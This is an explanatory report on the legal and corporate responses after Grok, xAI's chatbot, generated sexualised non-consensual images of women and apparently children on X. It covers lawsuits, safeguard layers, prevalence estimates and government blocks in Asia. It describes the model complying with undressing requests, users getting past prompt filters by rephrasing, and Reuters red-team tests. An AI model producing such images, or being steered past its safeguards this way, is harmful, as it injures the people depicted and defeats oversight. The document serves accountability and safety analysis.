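# Company and legal responses when deployed generative models produce illegal content

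## What counts as illegal output and who answers for it

The text, images, video or sound that a generative AI model produces on request can be illegal. Examples include photographs altered to show real women undressed, sexual images of children, Holocaust denial and false claims that someone committed a crime. Legislators wrote most of the relevant law with human authors and publishers in mind, so courts and regulators have had to work out who is responsible for a model's output. Many of the disputes concern Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, people used it to make sexualised images of women and children on X, the social network Musk also controls.

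### Kinds of illegal output

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual depictions of children, and many countries ban it even when the image is entirely computer-generated. Non-consensual intimate images are sexual or nude depictions of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Some are made by nudification, the use of AI to undress a person in an ordinary photograph. Some countries ban certain statements, as Germany and France do with Holocaust denial. Defamation is a false statement of fact that harms a reputation. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for processing personal data, which is information about an identifiable person, such as their face. Output can also infringe copyright if it reproduces a protected work without permission.

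The categories of illegal output overlap. In March 2026 Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, won an order against xAI and X. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) treats the undressing of real people as a breach of the GDPR, because the model processes the victim's personal data. That reasoning does not cover sexual pictures of children who do not exist, so the court relied on the general Dutch law of wrongful acts for those pictures.

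A file that is illegal to own in one country can be legal to own in another. The British government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that making, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal whether or not AI generated it. In the United States, Steven Anderegg used the image model Stable Diffusion to create photorealistic sexual pictures of children, and prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing them and with sending one to a minor. On 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's case summary *U.S. v. Anderegg*. Under the ruling, the Constitution protects possession at home of AI-generated images that depict no particular child, as PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession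 of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* explains. The consumer technology site Techlicious points out that the ruling addresses only the possession charge, so it offers little protection to a company whose model makes such pictures.

Laws also differ on how real a picture must look. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the U.S. federal law on intimate images, covers an AI-made picture only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic one. xAI, now renamed SpaceXSI, is making a similar argument in London, where the Labour MP Jess Asato is suing it over sexualised images of her that users made with Grok. The company took some of the images down and left others up. It argues that the remaining ones cannot invade her privacy because sensible viewers would recognise them as fictitious, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok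 Images Suit* (2026).

### User, developer, deployer and platform

Up to four parties may be involved when a model produces unlawful output. The user types the request. The developer, called the provider in EU law, builds the model and offers it to others. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a business with a chatbot on its website. A platform is a service where users share content with each other.

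Developers tend to blame the user for illegal output, and xAI has sued one. In July 2026 it filed a claim in a federal court in Texas against a South Carolina man, alleging that he used Grok to generate CSAM in breach of its terms of service. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what Grok makes*, describes the case as apparently the first of its kind and notes that xAI was also defending suits that put the responsibility on the developer.

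German courts have ruled against companies over false statements generated by their AI systems. In May 2026, a court ruled against a business whose chatbot had given false information about medical specialist titles, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*. A consumer association had sued the business, which denied responsibility for what the chatbot wrote. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* reports that a Munich court, in a preliminary ruling, held Google directly responsible for false claims in the AI-written summaries above its search results. Platforms have traditionally had the strongest defence because they host what others write, and US law gives them broad immunity for that content.

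Grok fits this scheme badly. In a private chat, the user receives the output and decides whether to publish it. On X, a user can tag the @grok account, which replies publicly. In that case, the user only requests the content, and the developer's system both generates it and publishes it on a platform with the same owner.

The Regional Court of Hamburg dealt with this arrangement in September 2025. A post from @grok had listed the German campaign group Campact among organisations that depend on state funding. Campact denied receiving any, and xAI offered no evidence for the statement. The court's order, LG Hamburg (2025), forbade xAI to repeat it, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court reasoned that whoever operates an account and presents statements on it has adopted them as its own, even if an AI wrote them. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*,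 the AI authorship also counted against xAI, because the chatbot described its statements as fact-based and users would therefore give them extra weight.

The Amsterdam judge, by contrast, found that a court can order the party that controls an image generator to prevent unlawful images without first deciding whether that party is liable for them. The defendants were xAI, which develops and maintains Grok, and the two companies that run X, one in Europe and one elsewhere. They argued that the user makes the image and merely "uses Grok as a tool", but the judge said this does not matter for an injunction.

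Neither order settles who must pay damages, but the London case may come closer to doing so. The company says that it did not determine what users typed. Asato replies that the company built the model, rewrote users' requests to add its own graphic detail, and published the results from an account it controls. If she can prove the rewriting, it will be hard to describe Grok as a passive tool.

### Laws on making, sharing and managing risk

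In Britain, Part 7 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create a realistic intimate image of an adult without their consent. Requesting such an image is a separate offence, even if nobody ever makes it. Altering a photograph is not an offence under these provisions if the result shows nothing intimate that the original did not show. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought both offences into force on 6 February 2026, some weeks after the Grok images had spread.

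US federal law on intimate images of adults applies when they are published. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a person who knowingly publishes a convincing intimate fake of an identifiable adult without consent faces up to two years in prison if the publication causes harm or the person intended it to. Making such a fake without publishing it is not an offence under this Act. The Act also requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

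A third approach regulates how a service is run rather than individual images. Britain's Online Safety Act requires certain services to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content. The regulator, Ofcom, treats AI output that users share on a platform like anything else they post. But Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search several websites or databases and cannot produce pornography. The Act did cover X as a platform, but the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) notes that Ofcom's investigation could look at the spread of the pictures and not at the use of Grok to create them. Parliament has since passed the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online*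 (2026), requires chatbots to protect users from illegal content as well.

None of these approaches is aimed directly at the company that built the model, but some newer laws target the tool itself. The government's overview of the British Act, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lists a new offence of making or supplying nudification tools. The same Act bans models adapted to generate CSAM, with up to five years in prison, though the factsheet says that this offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose general models others misuse. In the United States, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) examines 63 state laws on AI-made intimate images and finds only five that explicitly target technology companies. Tennessee's law depends on what a tool's maker designed it for, so it probably wouldn't cover a general-purpose chatbot. Arkansas's law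 could easily cover one, because it lets the attorney general sue if people used an image generator for deepfakes and the developer lacked reasonable safeguards.

### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard is any measure that stops or reduces illegal output. A user might upload a photograph of a clothed colleague and ask an image model to undress her.

The developer's first chance to prevent this came much earlier, when it chose the training data. What a model can generate depends on the images it was trained on. DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, could not produce naked men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. Removing sexual images from the training data therefore helps, but only up to a point. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still generate CSAM after such filtering.

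The prompt filter is next. It is a separate program that reads the request and rejects prohibited kinds. xAI told the Amsterdam court that it had such filters for CSAM. Because these filters check what the user writes, users can try to evade them by rephrasing. If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse, because its developer trained it to decline. But the model can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it consented. Offlimits complained that Grok did not check whether the person in an uploaded picture had consented or whether that person was an adult. An output filter then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. It can detect nudity and catch content that an innocent-looking request concealed, but it can't determine consent either.

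With an ordinary chatbot, the user has to save a generated picture and post it somewhere to publish it. Grok removed that step by posting pictures directly in its replies on X.

Once an image is posted, the platform operates the safeguards. The victim has to find the image and report it, and the platform has to take it down. Platforms can also compare uploads with a list of digital fingerprints, known as hashes, of images that victims have already reported. UKTN describes a government "do not share" list that works this way. Hash matching stops known images from being reposted, but it can't catch newly generated ones.

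Pre-deployment testing checks a model or feature before release, including for misuse, and shows developers whether these measures work. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The law hinders this testing for CSAM, because a successful test produces an illegal image. The defendants in Amsterdam said they had not tried prompts that specified a minor's age, because this is prohibited. The judge found that hard to reconcile with their assurance that Grok could not generate such material. Britain's new Act addresses this legal obstacle by letting a minister permit selected organisations to possess CSAM generators for testing.

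### What a company or a state can do afterwards

Once illegal output has appeared, a company can choose among measures that differ a good deal in reach.

| Company response | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Further views of one picture or post | Copies elsewhere, and the next picture |
| Account ban | One user's access | The same person with a new account |
| Paywall | Free and anonymous use of one interface | Paying users, and free use through other interfaces |
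| Geoblocking (disabling a feature in certain countries) | Use from those countries | Use from elsewhere against people who live there |
| Feature suspension | All use of the feature, lawful use included | Use of the same model through other products |
| Retraining | Some of the model's ability or readiness to produce the material | Requests that the training did not foresee |
| Withdrawal | All use through the company | Use of copies that people have already downloaded |

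The paywall row is based on what happened at X. On 9 January 2026, X limited image requests to @grok to paying subscribers, but journalists soon found that free users could reach the same model through the Grok website, the app and other parts of X. As Ding and colleagues observe, one model can be available in many places, and restricting access in one leaves the others open. The problem is worse for downloadable models. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned models made to depict real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another site.

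Geoblocking a function in one country does not protect the people who live there from users elsewhere. The Amsterdam order protects residents of the Netherlands, and Offlimits (2026) concludes that xAI must switch the function off worldwide because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live. This is the winning party's reading, but it follows quite naturally from the wording of the order, and blocking only Dutch users would plainly not satisfy it.

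States have slower tools, and most of them rely on the company to act. An information request obliges the company to explain what happened. It stops nothing by itself, but a regulator can hardly prove a breach without the answers. Blocking a service takes effect immediately, but only within the country. When Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access to Grok in January 2026, most of their residents could no longer use it, but people abroad could still make pictures of Indonesians and Malaysians. Fines take longer. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but only after an investigation in which the company may respond, and collecting from an American firm is also difficult. An injunction can require a change to the product within days, but its force depends on the penalty for disobeying it. Under the Amsterdam order, xAI must pay €100,000 for each day it disobeys, up to €10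 million, which a company of its size can afford.

Only prosecution can put a person in prison. Prosecutors pursue users case by case, and they depend on someone noticing the crime. Investigators found Anderegg only because Instagram's owner, Meta, flagged a picture he had sent to a minor. Prosecutors can also pursue the companies, and in France they opened a criminal investigation after complaints about the Grok images.

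## Grok's image editing on X and the restrictions xAI imposed

Grok has been part of X since December 2024. On 29 December 2025, X added a feature that let users edit photographs with Grok, and within days people were using it to digitally undress women and children in public replies. xAI imposed restrictions on 9 and 14 January 2026. These ended the mass production of such images by Grok's public account, but the account still produced some, and weeks later the chatbot was still making them on request outside public posts.

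### Warnings in 2025

Musk marketed Grok as more fun and irreverent than other chatbots. Its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, had a "Spicy" mode for sexual material. Oregon, which sued the company in November 2026, argues that this mode was part of an effort to set Grok apart from competitors and attract users (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). TechCentral.ie reports that Musk has defended the adult setting by saying it allows only upper-body nudity, as R-rated US films do.

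Oregon also argues that xAI knew about the danger from its own reports to the CyberTipline, which American companies use to report suspected child exploitation. Since 2025 xAI has sent more than 135,000 reports, and fewer than 13,500 of them initially gave investigators enough to act on. The total is weaker evidence than it looks, because a working filter also generates reports and some may come from after the launch on X, since Silverman gives no end date. The missing details are harder to excuse, because investigators can't follow up a tip without them.

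### The surge after the launch

To have Grok edit someone else's photograph, a user only had to tag @grok under it and describe the change. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that the photograph was often already on X, so an abuser no longer needed a separate tool or a copy of the picture to upload.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count the images posted by Grok's X account. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. His posts probably contributed to the increase, but the editing feature was only two days old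 and might have spread quickly anyway.

Victims could do little to stop the edits or get the images removed. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that two strangers had altered a photograph of her and her boyfriend at a bar. One of them had removed him and put her in a bikini. She and her friends reported the images but never got an answer. When she reported another post by one of the same users, X replied that it broke no rules, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). A costume performer blocked Grok and posted that she did not consent, but neither had any effect. Grok often replied to complaints with an apology and a promise to remove the image, but many of the images stayed online.

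The company showed little alarm at first. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Musk laughed at some of the undressed images and praised X's user growth. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images. Journalists who asked about them received only the reply "legacy media lies". X and xAI's combined reports to the CyberTipline rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January, a figure that Oregon now cites against them.

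### How many images there were

Several groups tried to measure the problem as it happened. Copyleaks, which makes software for detecting AI content, looked at Grok's public images on 31 December, Indicator reports. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed both images and requests. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, followed Grok's account for 24 hours, and Bloomberg published the result. The New York Times ran two AI models over part of its data and checked a selection by hand. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample and used AI to help classify it.

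| Count | Period | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks, in Indicator | 31 December | Observed stream of Grok images | About one non-consensual sexualised image a minute |
| AI Forensics | Published 5 January | More than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests | 53% of images showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Images posted by @grok | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour |
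| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 of 4.4 million images | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |

None of these groups tried to count illegal images. CCDH classed an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Its total would therefore include an image made for a woman who asked Grok to edit her own photograph to show her in a bikini. SpaceDaily points out that CCDH did not say how many of the images were made without consent. According to The Guardian, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined a much smaller sample of about 500 posts and found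 that nearly three quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added.

CCDH's figure for children is also an estimate. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of about one image in 230, then scaled that number up. Even if it classified all 101 correctly, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The figure covers pictures that appeared to show sexualised children and isn't a legal finding. AI Forensics' 2% would imply about 92,000 of the 4.6 million images, but that group counted everyone who looked 18 or younger, in sexual pictures or not, and used Google's Gemini model to judge their age.

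The estimates of overall size agree fairly well. The New York Times estimated 1.8 million images of women, and CCDH estimated almost two million, according to the news site Newswav. Oh's hourly count works out to about 160,000 images a day, compared with about 200,000 in the New York Times estimate. (Indicator mistakenly gives Oh's hourly figure of 6,700 as a daily total.) Oh also found that the other five leading websites for undressing images averaged 79 new images an hour. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

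### The warning to users and the limit to subscribers

The company's initial response came in the first week of January, when Musk wrote on X that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". This threat left the product unchanged and relied on X to find and punish offenders afterwards, which the student's experience suggests X was not doing well. It also didn't cover pictures that were humiliating but lawful.

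On Friday 9 January, the @grok account began telling users that image generation and editing were limited to paying subscribers, though Conger and colleagues date the change to the 8th. X had previously offered both for free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Most users lost access. X has subscribers' credit card details on file, so it could in theory identify anyone who misused the feature (Fortune, 2026).

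The number of images fell considerably after the paywall, but subscribers could still request the same things, and the app and website still offered free access. According to heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok*, WIRED had found that users were creating worse material on the website than on X. The material came to light because Google had indexed pages that were not meant to be public. Futurism reports that the free web version kept producing graphic images after the paywall, some apparently of children. Fontana and colleagues cite Lefkowitz, who audited 43 incidents and argues that the paid tier monetised the feature without addressing the underlying risk.

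### The restrictions of 14 January

On 14 January, X's safety team announced "technological measures" to stop the @grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the measures applied to all X users, including subscribers. Image generation through the account remained limited to paying subscribers. The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports that X also promised to geoblock images of people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" for users of both X and Grok where such images were illegal.

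By the time xAI restricted Grok's image editing on X, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and California had opened an investigation earlier that day. The British government welcomed the restrictions, while Ofcom continued to investigate X.

The restriction on editing images of real people covered only what the @grok account did in public. The next morning, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit pictures in the Grok app, on the website, and with the "Edit image" button on X. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* reported that the tool also generated images of people in bikinis on a free account in California. The geoblock was also supposed to apply to the app, but later that week PBS reported that it had not stopped Grok Imagine from generating explicit images.

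The geoblock was also weak because it depended on each country's law and X did not name the countries it covered. The Take It Down Act does not punish privately creating a fake intimate image of an adult, so a geoblock that follows local law would do little to stop an American from making one.

Conger and colleagues found that, in the following week, Grok's public account began ignoring most requests to put women in bikinis, though it still produced pictures of them in other close-fitting garments.

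Many older pictures also remained on X. The company said it removed high-priority material, including CSAM and non-consensual nudity, but Oregon's Department of Justice says nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that CCDH had identified were still accessible in posts on X a week or more later.

### Tests after the restrictions

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked it to put the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses and invented stories in which the subject had not consented. In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45, the reporter had said the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the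 reporter had said the picture would be used to degrade them. In a second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts.

The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the drop could be due to chance. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether they had changed anything between the rounds. Only seven of the 24 failures came with a message that called the request inappropriate. In others, Grok gave no answer, returned a generic error, or generated a different person, so some may not have been refusals.

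Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This shows that a general-purpose chatbot can recognise such requests. It is weaker evidence about illegal output, because the reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, the kind of image that the US Take It Down Act could cover. They also tested the Grok chatbot rather than its public account, which they agreed was no longer producing as many sexualised images. Around the same time, Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that the new safeguards blocked the more obvious requests but that users could still get round them.

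Fontana and colleagues studied the public account on a much larger scale. In late 2025 X had rejected their request for data under EU law, so they set up ten accounts that visited Grok's replies page at random times and saved the newest conversations. From 19 February to 27 March 2026 they collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and they could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

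An AI model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user appeared to request an intimate fake of a real person and Grok appeared to supply it. One person reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images. The share is 2.94% without the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person pictured and so may have consented. The daily share varied, peaking at slightly above 6%, but the abuse continued throughout the period.

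CCDH counted every picture that looked sexual, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, and they have no data from before the restrictions. The difference between CCDH's 65% and the 3% figure therefore does not show a fall. Fontana and colleagues' sample covers only part of what the account posted, yet it contains about 41 confirmed cases a day, all from after both rounds of restrictions.

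Swimwear, which X had named in its January announcement, appeared in only 5.2% of the confirmed cases. Users got Grok to make clothing more revealing in 60.4% of cases, replace it with a sexualised outfit in 54.1%, and remove clothing or increase nudity in 42.2%. A conversation could fall into several of these groups. These figures are consistent with a filter that recognises particular garments better than the purpose of an edit, though the researchers could not inspect the filter.

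A few people were responsible for much of the abuse. Of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases, 170 were repeat requesters, who accounted for 56.2% of the cases. The nine most active users accounted for 20.3%. If the paywall was working, these users were paying customers whom X could identify, which was X's stated reason for the paywall. Yet repeat requesters kept getting such images throughout the five weeks.

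Most of the conversations, 85.9%, targeted one person, and 80.9% of the targets appeared feminine. By public role, the targets divided as follows:

| Target | Share |
|---|---|
| Content creators | 25.1% |
| Celebrities | 23.9% |
| Private individuals | 22.7% |
| Other | 16.7% |
| Adult content creators | 6.2% |
| Politicians | 5.3% |

These roles are the least reliable part of the study. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, the AI model had assigned the right role only 52% of the time, often confusing private individuals with content creators. They think the share of private individuals may be too low. The main count relies on one annotator, who made all the final judgements to spare others from seeing the material. The pictures missing from 1,436 conversations may have included abuse that X or the users had already deleted. The study also covers only public conversations, so it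 cannot show what people made in the app.

In April, NBC News found dozens of AI-generated sexualised images of real women posted on X over the previous month. In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public Grok Imagine links on Grok's website, and dozens led to sexualised images or videos, some of them made without the subject's consent. Users had shared some of the links on X only days before. WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reports that the pages carried no dates, so some of the material may have predated the restrictions. But xAI was still hosting it five months after its January announcement. xAI took down the links that WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

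### The company's defence

Musk defended Grok in a 14 January post, which Tom's Guide reproduces in *I’m not aware of it*. He wrote that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. He said Grok makes images only when users ask for them and refuses to produce anything illegal, because its operating principle is to obey the law of each country or state. He added that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts leads to something unexpected, the company fixes the bug immediately.

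xAI made the same argument in July when it sued a user over CSAM, alleging that he had engineered prompts to defeat the safeguards, as Stanciuc reports. In November, in response to the Oregon suit and a similar one from Virginia, the company said that people who tried to make such images had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had acted promptly to tighten the protections and still adjusts them as abusers change tactics. It also said that classifiers, programs that sort content into permitted and prohibited, screen every prompt and check every output, and that it notifies law enforcement when someone tries to make illegal material.

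Musk's claim of "literally zero" does not strictly contradict CCDH's findings, because CCDH's definition of a sexualised image includes children in swimwear. It is harder to reconcile with the company's own lawsuit, in which the company alleges that a user made CSAM with Grok.

Some evidence supports the claim about adversarial prompting. The Trinity College researcher saw users coaching one another on prompts, and Lefkowitz's audit found substitute terms that people used to evade the safeguards. But the Reuters reporters described what they wanted in ordinary language, often adding that the subject had not agreed, and Grok usually produced the picture.

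The company could reply that those pictures were lawful in many places. This would fairly answer the charge that Grok makes illegal images, and it fits Musk's statement that Grok follows local law. But it wouldn't justify such pictures from the public Grok account, which X had said would stop putting real people in revealing clothing anywhere in the world. In November the company described its protections more narrowly, saying they were designed to refuse "explicit images of minors or real people".

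It did not say when it introduced the classifiers. If they were already running in February and March, the 1,526 images or sets of images confirmed by Fontana and colleagues had passed two checks before Grok posted them.

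## Blocks and compliance commitments in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and India

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026. All three began restoring access within about a month, after X or xAI promised to prevent further abuse. Italy had taken a similar approach to ChatGPT in 2023. India left Grok online but threatened to remove X's legal protection for what its users post. All four Asian governments got assurances within weeks, but they disclosed little about what the companies had promised or how anyone had checked it.

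### The three blocks

| Country | Legal power | Block began | What the block covered | Access restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Ministerial Regulation 5/2020 | 10 January | Grok; the minister did not say which of its services | Early February, conditionally |
| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | 11 January | The Grok application | 23 January |
| Philippines | Cybercrime Prevention Act 2012 | 16 January | Grok's own website and platform, but not Grok within X | 21 January |

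Indonesia was the first country to block the Grok chatbot itself, though Turkey had ordered some of its posts blocked in 2025. Indonesia's communications ministry relied on a rule that online services must not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material (Ashri, 2026, *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia*, Kompas). The word "facilitate" is useful because an image generator may make a picture without hosting it. Officials initially found that Grok had no effective safeguards against users making pornography from photographs of Indonesian residents, according to Fortune (2026). The ministry also summoned X to explain itself and present concrete technical measures, the Indonesian news agency ANTARA reports.

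Before blocking Grok, Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards. X's replies relied mainly on users reporting bad content, which the MCMC judged insufficient because it did not address the risks in the tool's design, according to The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026). The Star's *17 complaints against Grok spur meeting with X* (2026) reports that the MCMC had only 17 complaints, including eight social media posts that tagged officials and one complaint it had filed itself. That total is a poor measure of how many Malaysians Grok users had targeted, since victims have to find the picture before they can complain.

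Malaysia couldn't use its newer Online Safety Act against X because the Act covers only social media platforms with more than eight million users in Malaysia, and X has fewer. The Act came into force on 1 January 2026, with significant penalties and some response deadlines as short as an hour, according to Mayer Brown's *Short Deadlines, Significant Penalties* (2026).

The Philippines announced its block on 15 January, hours after X announced worldwide restrictions, according to The Standard's *Philippines to ban Grok over deepfakes* (2026). GMA News' *DICT* reports that the telecoms regulator ordered all internet providers to block Grok the next day. The government knew of no local case. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026) quotes officials who described the block as preventive and pointed to events in other countries.

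### Ways round the blocks

An internet provider can block Grok's website. It can't easily block Grok inside X, because encryption hides which part of X a customer is using. Unless X helps, the provider has to either block all of X or leave Grok available there.

BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* reported that users in the Philippines could still reach Grok through X after the Grok website was blocked. They could therefore still use X's "Edit image" button, which remained open to free users.

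Indonesia's block was also incomplete, at least at first. On the morning of 12 January, two days after the announcement, Kompas could still get answers from Grok on Grok's website and on X. The image tools worked only for paying subscribers, a limit X had set itself. Ashri suggests that the gaps arose because providers had not finished putting the block in place and because some people were using virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. Kompas tested once, so its result doesn't show how well the block worked over the following three weeks.

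### How access returned

The Philippine minister, Henry Aguda, publicly offered to unblock Grok if xAI protected Filipinos, adding that "you can use us as a reference in other countries", according to Gadget Pilipinas' *DICT Ready to Lift Grok AI Ban Following xAI Safety Pledges*. xAI had already asked for a meeting by the time Aguda confirmed the block. On 19 January his department called the issue resolved but gave no details of the fixes, according to the technology site Technobaboy (2026).

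Philippine officials then gave two different accounts of xAI's promise. The country's cybercrime agency said xAI would disable the image-manipulation features that people could use to make deepfakes and entirely remove pornography from the service, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) lists more modest measures behind the decision to lift the ban on 21 January, namely tighter restrictions on prompts about real people and stronger enforcement of the rules for users. These measures would still let the tool edit photographs, so either xAI had promised less than the agency said, or the government accepted less than xAI had promised.

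In Malaysia, X's representatives met the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, on 21 January and told him that users could no longer edit images or videos to produce obscene material, as Free Malaysia Today's *Grok can no longer generate explicit content, says Fahmi* (2026) reports. He told them to verify this with the MCMC, which lifted its restriction on Grok two days later, subject to continuous monitoring, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

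Indonesia waited longest to restore access to Grok. On 26 January its minister, Meutya Hafid, told parliament that Grok would remain blocked until the government was certain of its compliance, according to The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026). Access began to return after X sent her a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on access to some features, stricter internal policies and an incident response procedure. A senior official told ANTARA that the letter was "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". He said the ministry would keep verifying the measures and would block Grok again if it found violations.

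### India's notice to X

On 29 December 2025, India's IT ministry told all platforms to review how they moderated content, according to the legal news site JurisHour. On 2 January 2026, it sent X a formal notice about Grok. X had to remove obscene material immediately and report on its actions within 72 hours, by 5 January, according to The Wire (2026). The ministry also asked for a technical and governance review of Grok.

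The notice threatened X with the loss of its "safe harbour" under Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, according to LiveLaw (2026). Safe harbour protects a platform from liability for what its users post if it follows certain rules of care. Without it, X and its officers could be directly liable. It is doubtful that safe harbour ever covered Grok's public replies, because the company's own system writes and posts them.

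X responded publicly before it replied to the ministry. On 4 January its safety team said that X removes illegal content, permanently suspends the accounts responsible and works with governments, according to Telangana Today's *X says it acts against illegal content* (2026). The team was taking Musk's position that responsibility lies with the user.

The ministry extended the deadline to 5 p.m. on 7 January. X replied that it respected Indian law. Outlook Business' *Govt Asks X For More Details, Specific Action Taken* reports that government sources told the Press Trust of India the reply was "detailed, but not adequate", and the ministry wrote to X again. According to Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns*, X had offered to act against users who made such material but had not clearly explained which technical safeguards would prevent it. The MCMC made much the same complaint about the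 replies it received that week.

On 11 January, government sources said that X had admitted its mistake, removed about 3,500 pieces of content, deleted more than 600 accounts and promised to comply with Indian law. The Hitavada's *X accepts mistake, removes 600 accounts; assures compliance* (2026) and Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* (2026) both reported this, but neither confirms the other because both relied on unnamed officials, who had reason to present the notice as a success.

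Even if the figures are right, 3,500 items amount to only about half an hour of the @grok account's sexualised output that week, by Genevieve Oh's count. The comparison is a little unfair to X, because the removals may have covered only what the ministry had flagged. The sources also mentioned enhanced measures to prevent new pictures, which the ministry had been asking about all along.

### What the commitments were worth

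The public knows these commitments mainly through officials' summaries, which are too vague to show whether X has kept them. One promise to Indonesia, "strengthening technical safeguards", doesn't specify which requests Grok will refuse. Malaysia's regulator did not say what X had changed, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot*. Someone in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur whom a Grok user digitally undressed in March could complain that the picture was illegal, but would struggle to show that X had broken its commitments.

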